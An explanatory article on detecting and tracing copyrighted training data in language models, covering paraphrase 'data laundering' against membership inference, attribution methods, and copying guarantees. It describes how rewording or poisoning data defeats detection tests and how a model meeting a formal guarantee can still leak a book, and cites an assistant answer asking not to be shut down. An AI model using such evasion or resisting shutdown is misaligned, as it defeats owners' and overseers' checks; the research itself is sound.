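The novelist has only the first sentence, and a difference of 0.02 is too small to mean anything. The third sentence is her guess at how the developer might have reworded the first. It is close enough to the developer's version to reveal part of the trace. The main remedy for data laundering is to make such guesses systematically.

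### How much rewriting hides

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, one on Wikipedia articles and the other on versions of those articles that GPT-4o had rewritten in a lyrical style. They then tested both copies with the original wording.

In this experiment, the loss test's AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.539. At a 5% false positive rate, the test caught every training article on the first copy but only 4% on the second, about the same as flagging articles at random. Four other tests did little better on the second copy, with AUCs between 0.521 and 0.603. The best of them, which used a reference model, caught 10%.

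The perfect score on the first copy is due in large part to repetition in training. In these experiments, the model typically went through about 100 articles 30 times, and a text that a model has seen only once is much harder to detect. The tests might therefore have failed on an owner's book even if the developer had trained on it without rewriting it.

The lyrical style was also a severe case. When Li and colleagues tried 23 styles on Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, the loss test averaged an AUC of 0.637 and detected 10.7% of the articles at a 5% false positive rate. Some of the trace survives in the original wording, and how much varies considerably with the style.

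Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, provide an independent check. They exposed a model once to paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the original news articles. The loss test flagged 10% of the originals at a threshold meant to flag 5% of unused texts. In another experiment, after a model made several passes over paraphrases, testing the originals detected that exposure with an AUC of 0.89. Repetition can apparently make even a thorough rewrite detectable.

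### Guessing how the developer rewrote the texts

Li and colleagues call their remedy synthesis data reversion. The owner needs a collection of her own texts (the candidates), comparable reference texts, and a second model to do the rewriting. The method then works as follows:

1. The second model writes an instruction for each of 23 styles, such as lyrics, interviews, recipes and legal terms. It rewrites a few candidates in each style and works out how texts in that style typically open.
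2. It rewrites the first sentences of some candidates to fit each opening, and the tested model continues them. The owner records the model's confidence, which is the average probability of its most likely next token, and keeps the five styles with the highest confidence.
3. The second model rewrites every candidate and every reference text in each of the five styles. The owner runs an ordinary test, such as loss, on the results and keeps the style that best separates the two sets.
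4. The tested model continues the first sentence of some rewritten texts. The second model compares each continuation with the rewritten text and suggests changes to the instruction, for example asking for more vivid imagery. The owner keeps a new instruction only if it separates the two sets better, and repeats this step up to a fixed number of times, usually ten.
5. She reports the ordinary test's result on texts rewritten with the final instruction.

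The second step assumes that a model trained on lyrical rewrites will continue a lyrical opening with more confidence. That is reasonable, but some styles are easy for any model to predict. Legal boilerplate might score well even if the developer never used it, so subtracting a reference model's confidence would help. The step also requires token probabilities, so it suits open-weight models best.

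The method recovered part of the lost signal. These are the loss test's average results before and after the search:

| Training texts and model | AUC before | AUC after | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 23 styles on the search list, Pythia | 0.637 | 0.766 | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| Wikipedia, 10 styles not on the list, Pythia | 0.627 | 0.755 | 9.2% | 22.9% |
| Wikipedia, the same 10 styles, Llama-2 | 0.645 | 0.736 | 11.1% | 26.9% |
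| Web pages, the same 10 styles, Pythia | 0.584 | 0.673 | 7.2% | 13.0% |
| Hacker News, the same 10 styles, Pythia | 0.542 | 0.627 | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The last two columns use a 5% false positive rate. At 1%, the share caught in the first row rises from 4.7% to 11.2%.

Even the better results would be weak grounds for accusations. If a publisher tested 1,000 works and the developer had used 100 of them, she would flag about 26 works correctly and 45 wrongly at the rates in the first row, so 63% of her accusations would be wrong. At a 1% false positive rate, she would flag about 11 correctly and 9 wrongly.

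The owner doesn't need to know which model did the developer's rewriting. When GPT-4o had rewritten the texts, the search worked about as well with Claude or DeepSeek as the second model. The search also helped with a collection of rude sentences that people had rewritten to be polite. The loss test's AUC rose from 0.687 to 0.751, although another test's fell from 0.649 to 0.566.

The final instruction is poor evidence of what the developer did. Of the 23 recovered instructions that Li and colleagues print beside the true ones, only 7 name the right style. For example, the search produced an instruction to write a list of frequently asked questions when the true style was a news report, yet the average AUC of the tests still rose from 0.793 to 0.904. A wrong guess can share enough wording with the developer's version to be useful. An expert should therefore report how well the sets separate,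 and shouldn't claim to have discovered the developer's method.

### Could the search create the gap it finds?

The search keeps whichever instruction makes the candidates look most different from the reference texts. A defendant could object that anyone who tries enough instructions will find one that separates any two sets by chance.

The size of the problem depends on how many texts there are. If a worthless test compares *m* candidates with *n* reference texts, chance makes its AUC vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about

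√[(*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)]

With 100 texts in each set, the standard error of a worthless instruction's AUC is about 0.04. The search compares about 15 instructions, five for the styles and ten that refine them. If their scores were independent, the best of 15 worthless instructions would have an AUC of about 0.57 on average. With only 20 texts in each set, the average would be 0.66, which is higher than the recovered score for Hacker News. The real inflation would be smaller because all 15 instructions rewrite the same texts, so their scores tend to be correlated.

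Li and colleagues chose the instruction and computed the final score on the same 200 texts, so their results may include some of this inflation. However, they also ran a control on a model that had trained on neither the candidates nor any rewrite of them. They ran four tests on each of two collections, and all eight AUCs after the search were between 0.440 and 0.499. This is good evidence that the search doesn't routinely create a gap, but it doesn't establish the false positive rate of the whole procedure, which a court would want to know.

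An owner can reduce the problem by searching with half of her texts and computing the final score on the other half. To estimate how often luck would produce her result, she can also mix the candidates and reference texts, divide them at random into two new sets, and repeat the entire search. If none of 99 such repeats separates its sets as well as the real search did, luck alone would produce so large a gap about 1% of the time. With five refinements, one search took Li and colleagues about four hours and $13, so 99 repeats would cost roughly $1,300.

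Neither precaution helps if the reference texts aren't comparable to the candidates. If a publisher used newer novels as references, the search might find an instruction that brings out the older books' vocabulary. The gap would then appear in both halves of the data and disappear when she shuffled the texts. Li and colleagues avoided this by drawing both sets at random from the same articles. A publisher who can't do the same should repeat the final test on a model that can't have trained on her books. If a company has fine-tuned a public model, the original public model may work. A similar gap in that model would suggest that differences between the texts caused the gap.

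### The judge, the prosecutor and the accused

Ertan and colleagues ask whether membership inference could serve as evidence against a developer that has reworded its training data. They describe a dispute between a prosecutor, an accused developer, and a judge. The prosecutor presents a text, queries the model, and claims that the developer trained on that text. The developer knows what the training data contained and may have reworded it. The judge can't see the training data and has to choose a score above which the test counts as positive.

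They argue that a test is reliable enough for this purpose only if rewording that preserves the meaning doesn't change the result. Their formal definition compares a model's scores for two wordings of the same text. Their experiments instead change the wording the model trains on and always test with the original, which is closer to what a rights owner would face.

Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small 2024 model, on five collections that included scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and web pages. For some of the runs, three commercial models had paraphrased the texts. The researchers then applied nine tests, including loss, Zlib, Min-K% and a test with a reference model. One test uses only a text's vocabulary and never queries the model. Its AUC stayed between 0.498 and 0.528, so differences in vocabulary between the training and reference texts can't explain the other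 results.

The results depended heavily on the kind of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, while a cheaper method called LoRA leaves them fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The table averages the results for two of the tests over the five collections, with the share caught at a 1% false positive rate:

| Fine-tuning and test | AUC, trained on originals | AUC, trained on paraphrases | Caught, originals | Caught, paraphrases |
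|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, loss | 0.67 | 0.57 | 3% | 2% |
| LoRA, reference model | 0.88 | 0.71 | 17% | 6% |
| Full, loss | 1.00 | 0.89 | 100% | 27% |
| Full, reference model | 1.00 | 0.98 | 100% | 86% |

Ertan and colleagues acknowledge that AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 remain under full fine-tuning. That range describes the average test. The reference-model test did much better, catching 86% of the texts even though the model had trained only on paraphrases. Part of this signal may come from material the paraphrases left unchanged, such as headings and citations. A more drastic rewrite reduced the share caught to 38%.

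The paraphrasing didn't make the models less useful. Other models graded their answers to questions about the training material out of 100. The models trained on paraphrases averaged 52.8, those trained on originals 49.5, and the model without fine-tuning 47.8. The small differences suggest that the questions barely measured what the models had learned. Ertan and colleagues think paraphrased data may work slightly better, and if it does, a developer could have an innocent reason to use it.

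They conclude that these tests are not sufficient evidence on their own. That is clearly right about a negative result, but the experiment gives less reason to doubt a positive one. Rewording made the tests miss texts that the developer had used, but nothing in the results suggests that it made them flag more texts that the developer hadn't used.

In the original results for SOFT, an earlier method that rewords part of the training data, tests for identifying training texts did little better than guessing. Ertan and colleagues also report that SOFT's published code never loaded the fine-tuned weights, so the tests ran on the original model, which had not trained on the texts. After they fixed the code, the tests caught about 85% of the training texts on average under full fine-tuning, at a 1% false positive rate. An examiner who relies on a negative result should first confirm which version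 of the model produced it.

### Whose version the model saw

A positive result may show only that the model trained on some version of a work. Liu and colleagues took 200 news articles that had close copies elsewhere, as wire stories do, and trained models on the copies but not the articles themselves. They used models that had seen neither the articles nor the copies to set the test's threshold, which should have flagged 1% of unused articles. The test flagged 99.7% of the articles. Removing the closest copies from the training data and retraining didn't solve the problem.

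They recommend that an examiner who can't rule out close copies should report exposure to related content and give no verdict on the exact text. This may be enough for a rights owner if any version close to hers would support her complaint, but such a finding doesn't show who made that version. In the water-contract story, a developer might have collected the other site's rewritten article without having the reporter's original. A search for rewrites of the original could then succeed even though the developer had laundered nothing.

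Rewritten data can reach a developer by accident in other ways. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (2024) studies benchmarks, the sets of questions researchers use to compare models. It notes that a developer may unknowingly collect reworded benchmark questions, or train on text from another company's model that was already trained on those questions.

Knowledge can also pass between models without a rewrite of the source. *Data Laundering* (2024) uses its title to mean training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model that was trained on a benchmark. The student's scores on that benchmark can improve even if its training texts have no meaningful content. The owner would then have no reworded version to imitate in a search.

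Someone who controls part of the training data can also deliberately manipulate tests of whether a text was used in training. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can make a test give the wrong result for a chosen text, even if texts with a similar meaning count as the same work. The manipulation pushed the accuracy of existing tests well below chance.

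### From experiments to real models

In all of these experiments, researchers laundered the data themselves. There appears to be no confirmed public case of a developer rewording protected works to hide their use. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because successful laundering would leave little for an outsider to find. Confirmation would more likely come from a developer's own records or a former employee.

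The experiments also relied mostly on fine-tuning, in which a model may be trained on a small collection many times, whereas pretraining typically uses each text once. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that one exposure to a thorough rewrite leaves very little trace on the original wording. It is unknown whether a search for the right style could recover anything useful from a pretrained model. Li and colleagues and Ertan and colleagues tested models that had at most about 7 billion parameters and are now at least two years old. Larger models often memorize more, which might help an owner.

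Someone with access to the weights can also train a copy of the model further, rewarding it for reproducing the rest of a passage from its opening. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*. Passages from the original training data should be easier for the copy to reproduce. On excerpts from books, the method had an AUC of 0.784 with the original wording and 0.745 with paraphrases, compared with 0.606 and 0.572 for the loss test.

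In that experiment, however, the model had trained on the originals, and Yin and colleagues paraphrased the test passages, which is the reverse of data laundering. The books outside the training data were also newer, so the scores may partly reflect the books' age. On Wikipedia pages chosen to reduce that problem, the AUC was only 0.606 with the original wording and 0.566 with paraphrases.

The novelist can use neither method on a commercial chatbot that hides its weights and probabilities. She also has only one book, and a search would need a collection of separate works. A publisher that has a hundred novels and suspects an open-weight model is in a much better position.

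## Tracing an output to training documents

A publisher that tests a model for its own books already knows which works to look for. Sometimes people have only an output and want to know which training documents it came from. Suppose a chatbot writes a story with the sentence "The lamp drank the last of the oil," and the novelist believes that it came from her lighthouse novel. She could be making any of three claims, and each needs a different method:

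| Claim | Method |
|---|---|
| A training document contains the same words | Exact search |
| A training document resembles the output | Embedding retrieval |
| The output would have differed without the document | Influence estimates or, better, retraining |

If forty blogs quote a sentence from a novel, a model might have written that sentence even if its developer had left the novel out of the training data. A document can also influence an output without sharing its wording. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) examined an answer in which an AI assistant asked not to be shut down. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the training passage with the highest estimated influence was a scene from a novel in which a lonely computer named Hal pleads with its crew. The scene shared few words with the answer.

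### Searching for the same words

OLMoTrace is a search tool from the Allen Institute for AI. It highlights the parts of an answer that occur word for word in the training data of the institute's open OLMo models. For the largest, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes five steps:

1. Find the longest runs of words in the answer that also occur in the training data, without crossing the end of a sentence.
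2. Keep the most distinctive runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. The program multiplies together how common each token is, so long runs of rare words come first.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each run.
4. Merge overlapping runs, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, the keyword formula, using the prompt and the answer as the query.

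The institute prepared an index in advance because reading trillions of tokens for every answer would take too long. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that starts there. To trace "The lamp drank the last of the oil before dawn," the program finds where that text would fall in the list. The longest match for its opening words must be at one of the two neighboring entries. The program repeats this for every starting point in the answer, and the whole search takes about 4.5 seconds.

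Many of the results are only loosely related to the answer. When GPT-4o rated their relevance from 0 to 3, the top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. A match can also lead to the wrong source. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included "I'm going on an adventure," and the tool found the phrase in a piece of Hobbit fan fiction. Bilbo says that line in the 2012 film, so the fan fiction probably borrowed it from there. A five-word match is also far too short to show memorization. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of an answer or as citations for it.

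### Searching for similar documents

Exact search fails when the model has changed the wording. In code, renaming one variable breaks a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo et al., 2026) describes a two-step search for such cases. An embedding search first picks the 100 most similar snippets, and winnowing, the method behind the plagiarism checker MOSS, then ranks them by shared fragments of code.

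Gurioli and colleagues tested the program on 100,000 snippets, replacing some of the names in the queries with random strings. For fragments of 30 tokens, it ranked the true source about as well as winnowing alone, and from 60 tokens upward it did up to 5.4% better. However, the queries were cut from the snippets rather than written by a model. The researchers also left out more heavily rewritten code, because it may combine many sources and have no single correct answer.

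Embedding retrieval now works on very large collections. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model that Guide Labs designed so that people could trace its outputs. Guide Labs split 1.5 trillion tokens of training text into about 11 billion chunks and computed an embedding of 1,024 numbers for each. It then compressed each embedding from 4,096 bytes to 64, which still left an index of 808 gigabytes. When Steerling generates a passage, a small additional network converts the model's internal representation of it into the same kind of embedding, and a search of the index returns the chunks with the nearest embeddings.

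In a test with 1,000 queries, each query was a chunk from the index, and the search returned that same chunk among its first ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that compression did little damage, but it doesn't show that the retrieved chunks affected what the model wrote. Madsen and colleagues call their method "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

Retrieval could still help detect data laundering. If a developer trained on a reworded copy of the lighthouse novel, an embedding search might find the copy, and an examiner could then compare it with the original by hand.

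### Estimating what difference a document made

Nobody can afford to retrain a model without each document in turn, so researchers estimate the result from the finished model. Most of them use influence functions, which come from statistics. If *q* is the output and *z* is a training document, then

influence of *z* on *q* = ∇L(*q*) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(*z*)

L is the loss. ∇L(*q*) is the gradient of the output's loss, a list with one number per weight for how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. ∇L(*z*) is the same list for the training document. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a change to the weights that makes the document more likely also makes the output more likely.

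H is the Hessian, a table that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move. Where the curve is steep, the rest of the training data holds a weight firmly in place and one document can hardly shift it. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, therefore reduces the importance of such weights. A positive result means that removing the document should make the output less likely. (Some papers put a minus sign in front because they calculate the effect of adding a document on the loss.)

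#### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights. One affects ordinary lighthouse vocabulary, which thousands of training documents use, and its curvature is 10. The other affects unusual metaphors, such as a lamp that drinks, and its curvature is 1. Real weights don't have such tidy roles. The gradient of the output's loss is (2, 1), and there are two training documents to compare:

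| Document | Gradient | Without the Hessian | With the inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse manual | (3, 1) | 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 | 2×3/10 + 1×1/1 = 1.6 |
| Novel | (1, 2) | 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 | 2×1/10 + 1×2/1 = 2.2 |

Without the Hessian, the manual appears more influential. With it, the novel does, because few other documents could have taught the model the metaphor.

Dividing a document's score by the number of training documents predicts how much removing it would change the output's loss. With 1,000 documents, removing the novel should raise the loss by 0.0022 and removing the manual by 0.0016. The novel ranks higher, but the output would be almost as likely without it. The formula also estimates the effect of removing only one document at a time, so it can miss the effect of removing the novel together with the forty blogs that quote it.

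#### Why large models need shortcuts

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, that makes 64 quintillion entries, so no computer could store the matrix, let alone invert it. The gradients are also a problem, because each training document's gradient would take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

The crudest shortcut is to leave out the Hessian, but in the toy case that would put the wrong document first. TrackStar, a Google DeepMind method, estimates the Hessian from the gradients. It also compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) used TrackStar to search all 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model's training data.

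K-FAC, another common shortcut, treats the network's layers as independent and assumes that the inputs to a layer are unrelated to the error signals coming back through it. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it replaces a table of about 280 trillion entries with two tables of about 17 million each. Grosse and colleagues used a refined version for their 52-billion-parameter model, but they could search only a fraction of the training data and probably missed some passages more influential than the Hal scene.

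The formula assumes that training found a single best set of weights, but developers normally stop before reaching one, and many different sets may be equally good. Grosse and colleagues explain that even an exact calculation would therefore give a result closer to the effect of slightly adjusting the finished model than to the effect of retraining it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting the data.

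### Do the estimates find the right documents?

Chang and colleagues found that the documents that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect a model's answer. They gave their model thousands of prompts, such as one asking which country Carleton College is in. BM25, a keyword search method, was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the answer, but worse at finding passages that made the answer more likely when the researchers trained the model on them for one more step. The gap narrowed as models grew. An encyclopedia publisher could therefore use keyword search to show that a training document contains a fact, and still be wrong to say that the model learned the fact from it.

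Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues reported a stricter test in *Under the Influence* (November 2026). They trained one small model on English Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both names in certain facts, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed many sentences that mentioned only one of the names, if that name was fairly rare. The model trained on the full text learned about 660 of the facts, and the other model still got roughly 400 of those right. The filter may have missed some sentences, but the result suggests that a model can often learn a fact without the documents that state it most directly.

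That left 261 facts that only the full model had learned. For these, the influence methods should have ranked the removed sentences highest. But at most 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both names, or 35% for a model trained on other text. With K-FAC, two-thirds of the top ten mentioned only one of the names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These probably ranked high because the methods adjust for each gradient's size, which gives more weight to a name in a very short text.

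These results don't prove that the other sentences had no influence, since a model may learn about Paris from many sentences that never mention France. The methods did better on some points of grammar. For sentences such as "There are few cars," up to 86% of the top ten used that construction, but for words like "himself" the best influence method reached only 30%, while BM25 scored 100%. The models were small, and each was trained only once. Still, Sindlinger and colleagues seem right to warn that influence estimates could lead to "unfair compensation" or "unwarranted blame".

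### Cheaper and different estimates

#### Recording gradients during training

Influence methods usually compute a gradient for every training document after training. This is wasteful, because the training program already calculated those gradients and threw them away. Traceprop keeps a compressed copy of each, along with the name of the file the text came from. During the same pass, it also collects the statistics that K-FAC needs.

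Nautiyal (2026), in *Traceprop*, measured the additional training time while fine-tuning two models with LoRA. LogIX is an earlier tool, here in its fastest configuration:

| Model | Traceprop | LogIX |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 11.3% | 27.0% |

Traceprop was faster but not more accurate. On a model small enough for Nautiyal to retrain hundreds of times on random parts of the data, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.641 for Traceprop and 0.639 for LogIX. On a model with 160 million parameters, the methods were indistinguishable. Gradient methods were also no better than simpler ones at finding mislabeled or planted training examples. Nobody has yet shown that Traceprop works for pretraining, in which a model sees most of its data.

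#### Training on the output instead

DABGO looks for the training passages that influenced an output by measuring how training on the output would change the model's predictions of those passages. It makes two copies of the model and adjusts each for ten steps, one to make the output more likely and the other to make it less likely. It treats the passages whose loss differs most between the copies as the most influential. DABGO avoids computing a gradient for each passage, but it still has to run every passage through both copies.

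Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, tested DABGO on two small models. One had trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia and the other on 2 million tokens of literature from Project Gutenberg. They took the ten passages each method ranked highest, trained the model on them for one more step, and measured how much the output's probability changed in either direction:

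| Method | Wikipedia | Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|
| DABGO | 78% | 355% |
| Embeddings (Gecko) | 30% | 216% |
| BM25 | 57% | 103% |
| TrackStar | 9% | 56% |
| Random passages | 9% | 50% |

This measure favors DABGO somewhat, since both depend on small changes to a finished model. It also counts passages that made the output less likely. Berdoz and colleagues therefore removed each method's top 20, 50 or 100 passages and retrained the Gutenberg model from scratch. Removing DABGO's passages raised the output's loss more than removing those chosen by any other method. This is the right kind of test, but it covered only four outputs. TrackStar's poor result is hard to reconcile with its success in the Google DeepMind study, though the two teams used different models and Berdoz and colleagues left out one of TrackStar's corrections.

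#### Building the model for attribution

A developer can also choose a design that makes outputs easier to trace. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, in which each prediction combines a few learned "prototypes", each close to a cluster of similar training passages. Influence can then be estimated from the prototypes rather than all the weights, which was about 500 times faster than older methods using the same memory. The models had up to 1.6 billion parameters, and their average accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of ordinary models.

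### Choosing the method that suits the claim

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) shows that different methods often pick different documents, so an expert's choice of method can affect the result. The study compared 12 methods from four families, which rely on gradients, a model's internal states, embeddings and shared words. It tested them on seven models of up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five datasets.

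For each pair of methods, the researchers checked whether the scores from one could predict which of two documents the other would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for two methods from the same family. Between families, it passed 65% only for embeddings and shared words. The methods also disagreed about which documents ranked highest. On one fact-tracing dataset, in the model the researchers examined closely, a gradient method and BM25 never shared more than one of their top five documents.

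Schoenegger and Roth note that someone acting in bad faith could exploit these differences by trying methods until one supports their claim. The novelist's expert might report BM25 results because BM25 ranks her book first for its unusual words. The developer's expert might prefer a gradient method that ranks a thousand generic sentences above the book. Each could describe the result as "the most influential training data", although BM25 doesn't measure influence.

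Trying several methods also increases the risk of a false hit. If four unrelated methods each have a false positive rate of 5%, the chance that at least one of them wrongly flags a given document is about 19%.

An expert should therefore state which claim she is testing, choose the method before seeing any results, and report every method she ran. She should also score reference texts as a control. If the novel ranks 40th among 10,000 documents, but a lighthouse novel published after the model's training ended would rank 35th, the novel's rank is very weak evidence.

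That control matters because an influence score doesn't show that a document was in the training data. The formula estimates what would happen if someone added or removed a document, so it gives a score to any text, including text the model wasn't trained on. The expert has to establish separately that the developer trained on the novel.

### Who can run each method

| Method | What it requires | Who can usually run it |
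|---|---|---|
| Exact search | The full training text and an index | The developer, or anyone if the data is public |
| Embedding retrieval | The training text and an embedding of each passage | The same |
| Influence functions and DABGO | The weights, the training text and a lot of computing | The developer, or researchers with an open model |
| Traceprop | Control of the training run | Only the developer |

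Open weights alone aren't enough to find an unknown source, because an outsider can score only the documents she has. In the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, only the company could search its training data for the two mathematicians' drafts.

If the chatbot is closed, the novelist can still search the web, and any public text collection the developer is known to have used, for the most distinctive phrases in the output. Some chatbots offer a similar search. Liu and colleagues mention a feature in Google's Gemini app that shows web pages resembling parts of an answer, but these come from a current web search, not from Gemini's training data. She should therefore check that a matching page existed before the model's training ended, for instance by looking for an archived copy, and that the chatbot didn't fetch the page while answering.

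If she finds a likely source, she can compare it with the output by hand and test whether the chatbot has memorized other passages from that source. She can also give the original prompt to models whose training ended before the source appeared. If they write the same phrase, the chatbot didn't need that source to produce it.

Finally, she can ask the developer to search its training data for a short list of phrases. With an index like the one behind OLMoTrace, each search takes seconds, and the developer can answer without handing over the data. She would have to trust that the developer searched everything, including the material it used in post-training. Even if the search finds nothing, the training data could still contain a reworded copy of her novel.

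## What model developers can do in advance

A developer has the model's weights, its training text and often a record of what users typed, while outsiders usually have none of these. The developer can use this access to make copying less likely or to leave evidence of where an output came from. These aims can conflict, because when a model retains less of each book, the book's author has less to detect.

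### Removing repeated copies

The simplest precaution is deduplicating the training data, since a model memorizes repeated works much more easily. Suppose a developer has collected six copies of the lighthouse novel. Four are identical files, one has different page breaks, and one is a scan with misread letters. Comparing file hashes removes three of the identical files. A search for near-duplicates, which looks for documents that share many runs of words, would probably remove two more copies.

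Neither search would remove a German translation, a piece of fan fiction, or the forty blogs that quote the same paragraph, so the training data would still contain many copies of that paragraph.

### Limiting the effect of one work

Differential privacy limits how much any one training item can change the finished model. Take two training sets that are identical except that one contains an additional item, and let *E* be any outcome, such as the chatbot writing a particular page of the novel. Training is differentially private if, whichever item and outcome we choose,

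chance of *E* with the item ≤ *e*^ε × chance of *E* without it + δ

and the same holds with the two training sets swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails. Developers usually achieve this by capping the size of each item's gradient and adding random noise during training. The noise tends to make the model less accurate.

If ε is 1, δ is zero, and a model trained without the novel has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing the page, a model trained with the novel has at most a 2.7-in-a-billion chance. But this limit applies to a single item. With ten copies of the novel, the factor rises from *e* to *e*^10, or about 22,000, so differential privacy needs deduplication to be useful. Similarly, if the developer splits the novel into 300 passages and protects each one as a separate item, the novel as a whole has almost no guaranteed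 protection.

The same formula limits membership inference. With ε at 1 and a 1% false positive rate, no test can have a true positive rate above 2.7%. A developer could therefore train on pirated novels this way and leave the novelists almost no evidence of it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) mentions a proposed mathematical rule for crediting sources that never requires a differentially private program to credit any. That would be a poor rule for settling disputes, because the developer would still have copied the books to train on them.

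### Blocking copied output

A filter can check each answer before the user sees it. The developer indexes the texts it wants to protect, and the filter blocks any answer that shares a long enough run of words with one of them. The table shows how a filter with an eight-word limit would treat three versions of "Mara carried the oil up to the lamp before dark."

| Answer | Longest shared run | Result |
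|---|---|---|
| "Mara carried the oil up to the lamp before nightfall." | 9 words | Blocked |
| "Mara carried the oil to the lamp before dark." | 5 words | Allowed |
| "At dusk Mara climbed the stairs, bearing fuel for the light." | 1 word | Allowed |

A five-word limit would catch the second version, but it would also block many answers that weren't copied, since runs that short often match by chance. The filter also can't distinguish users who are entitled to the text from those who aren't, so it might stop the novelist herself from having a chapter proofread.

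Filters can miss near-copies, a serious gap that can be much wider than in the *Gatsby* example. Cooper and colleagues put the chance that Llama 2 70B produces an exact copy of a passage from Virginia Woolf's *Orlando* at 0.07%, and the chance that it produces a copy within five small edits at 40.8%. A filter that blocked only exact copies of the whole passage would stop about one in 550 of these. Filters that look for shorter runs of matching text would stop more, depending on where the edits fall.

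A developer also can't assume that a low-probability passage will rarely appear. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a passage with a 1 in 1,000 chance may still be far more likely than any other continuation. Common methods that search for the most likely continuation would then return it every time.

A filter leaves the memorized text in the weights. If the developer releases those weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.

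### Guarantees against copying

Some researchers want a mathematical limit on copying instead of a filter that catches only material it recognizes. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), for example, presents a method for provably reducing copyright risk in any language model, though the value of such a proof depends on what it limits.

#### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed the first such definition, near access-freeness, in 2023. It compares the developer's model with a "safe" model trained without the work in question. For any prompt, no output may be more than 2^*k* times as likely from the developer's model as from the safe one. It follows that

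chance of copying the work ≤ 2^*k* × the safe model's chance of copying it

They also described a way to build such a model. The developer splits the training data in half and trains a model on each half. If the novel is in only one half, the other model is safe for that novel. For each possible output, the developer takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose a prompt has three possible continuations:

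| Continuation | Model trained with the novel | Safe model | Smaller value | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The novel's sentence | 90% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| An ordinary sentence | 6% | 60% | 6% | 60% |
| Another ordinary sentence | 4% | 40% | 4% | 40% |

The smaller values add up to about 10%, so scaling them to total 100% multiplies each by ten. The combined model is therefore ten times as likely as the safe one to write the novel's sentence, which makes *k* about 3.3, because 2^3.3 is roughly 10. Its chance of writing the sentence is still only 1 in 100,000, compared with 90% for the model trained on the novel.

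The guarantee weakens quickly as *k* grows. If the safe model's chance of copying is one in a billion, a *k* of 10 limits the real model's chance to about one in a million. With a *k* of 30, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

#### How such a model can still copy

Cohen proves that a model can satisfy this definition and still let users copy its training data word for word. One reason is that the limit covers only one prompt at a time. For example, a model could answer each prompt with a single 0 or 1, so that its answers together spell out the novel in binary. The model gives the right digit every time, which is only twice as often as a coin flip would, so it satisfies the definition with a *k* of 1. After a few million prompts, the user has the whole book. Cohen shows that a smaller *k* only slows this down.

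The method of combining two models has another weakness, which is that *k* can be different for each prompt. Suppose a prompt summarizes a scene, and the model trained on the novel always answers with the novel's sentence. The smaller value for every other continuation is then zero, and scaling turns the remaining 0.0001% into 100%. The model has kept within its limit, but for this prompt the limit is a million times the safe model's chance. The user needn't have typed any of the author's wording. In Cohen's example, a description of a rhyming book of advice about facing life's fears could bring back the text of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

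Cohen designed these models to fail, so they don't show that an ordinary model with near access-freeness would leak books. Cohen accepts that this protection may be useful in many practical settings, but a developer shouldn't describe it as proof that its model can't copy.

There is also a legal objection, which Cohen attributes to Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann. Someone who copied a book can't defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied the same text from somewhere else. A safe model might copy the novel's text from blogs if the text also appears there in its half of the data.

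#### Cohen's clean-room definition

Cohen's alternative borrows the idea of the clean room from software. It uses a hypothetical model, retrained without the novel and everything derived from it, including translations and fan fiction. A user is "blameless" if her chance of producing something substantially similar to the novel with that model is at most a small number, β. The same must hold for every other copyrighted work.

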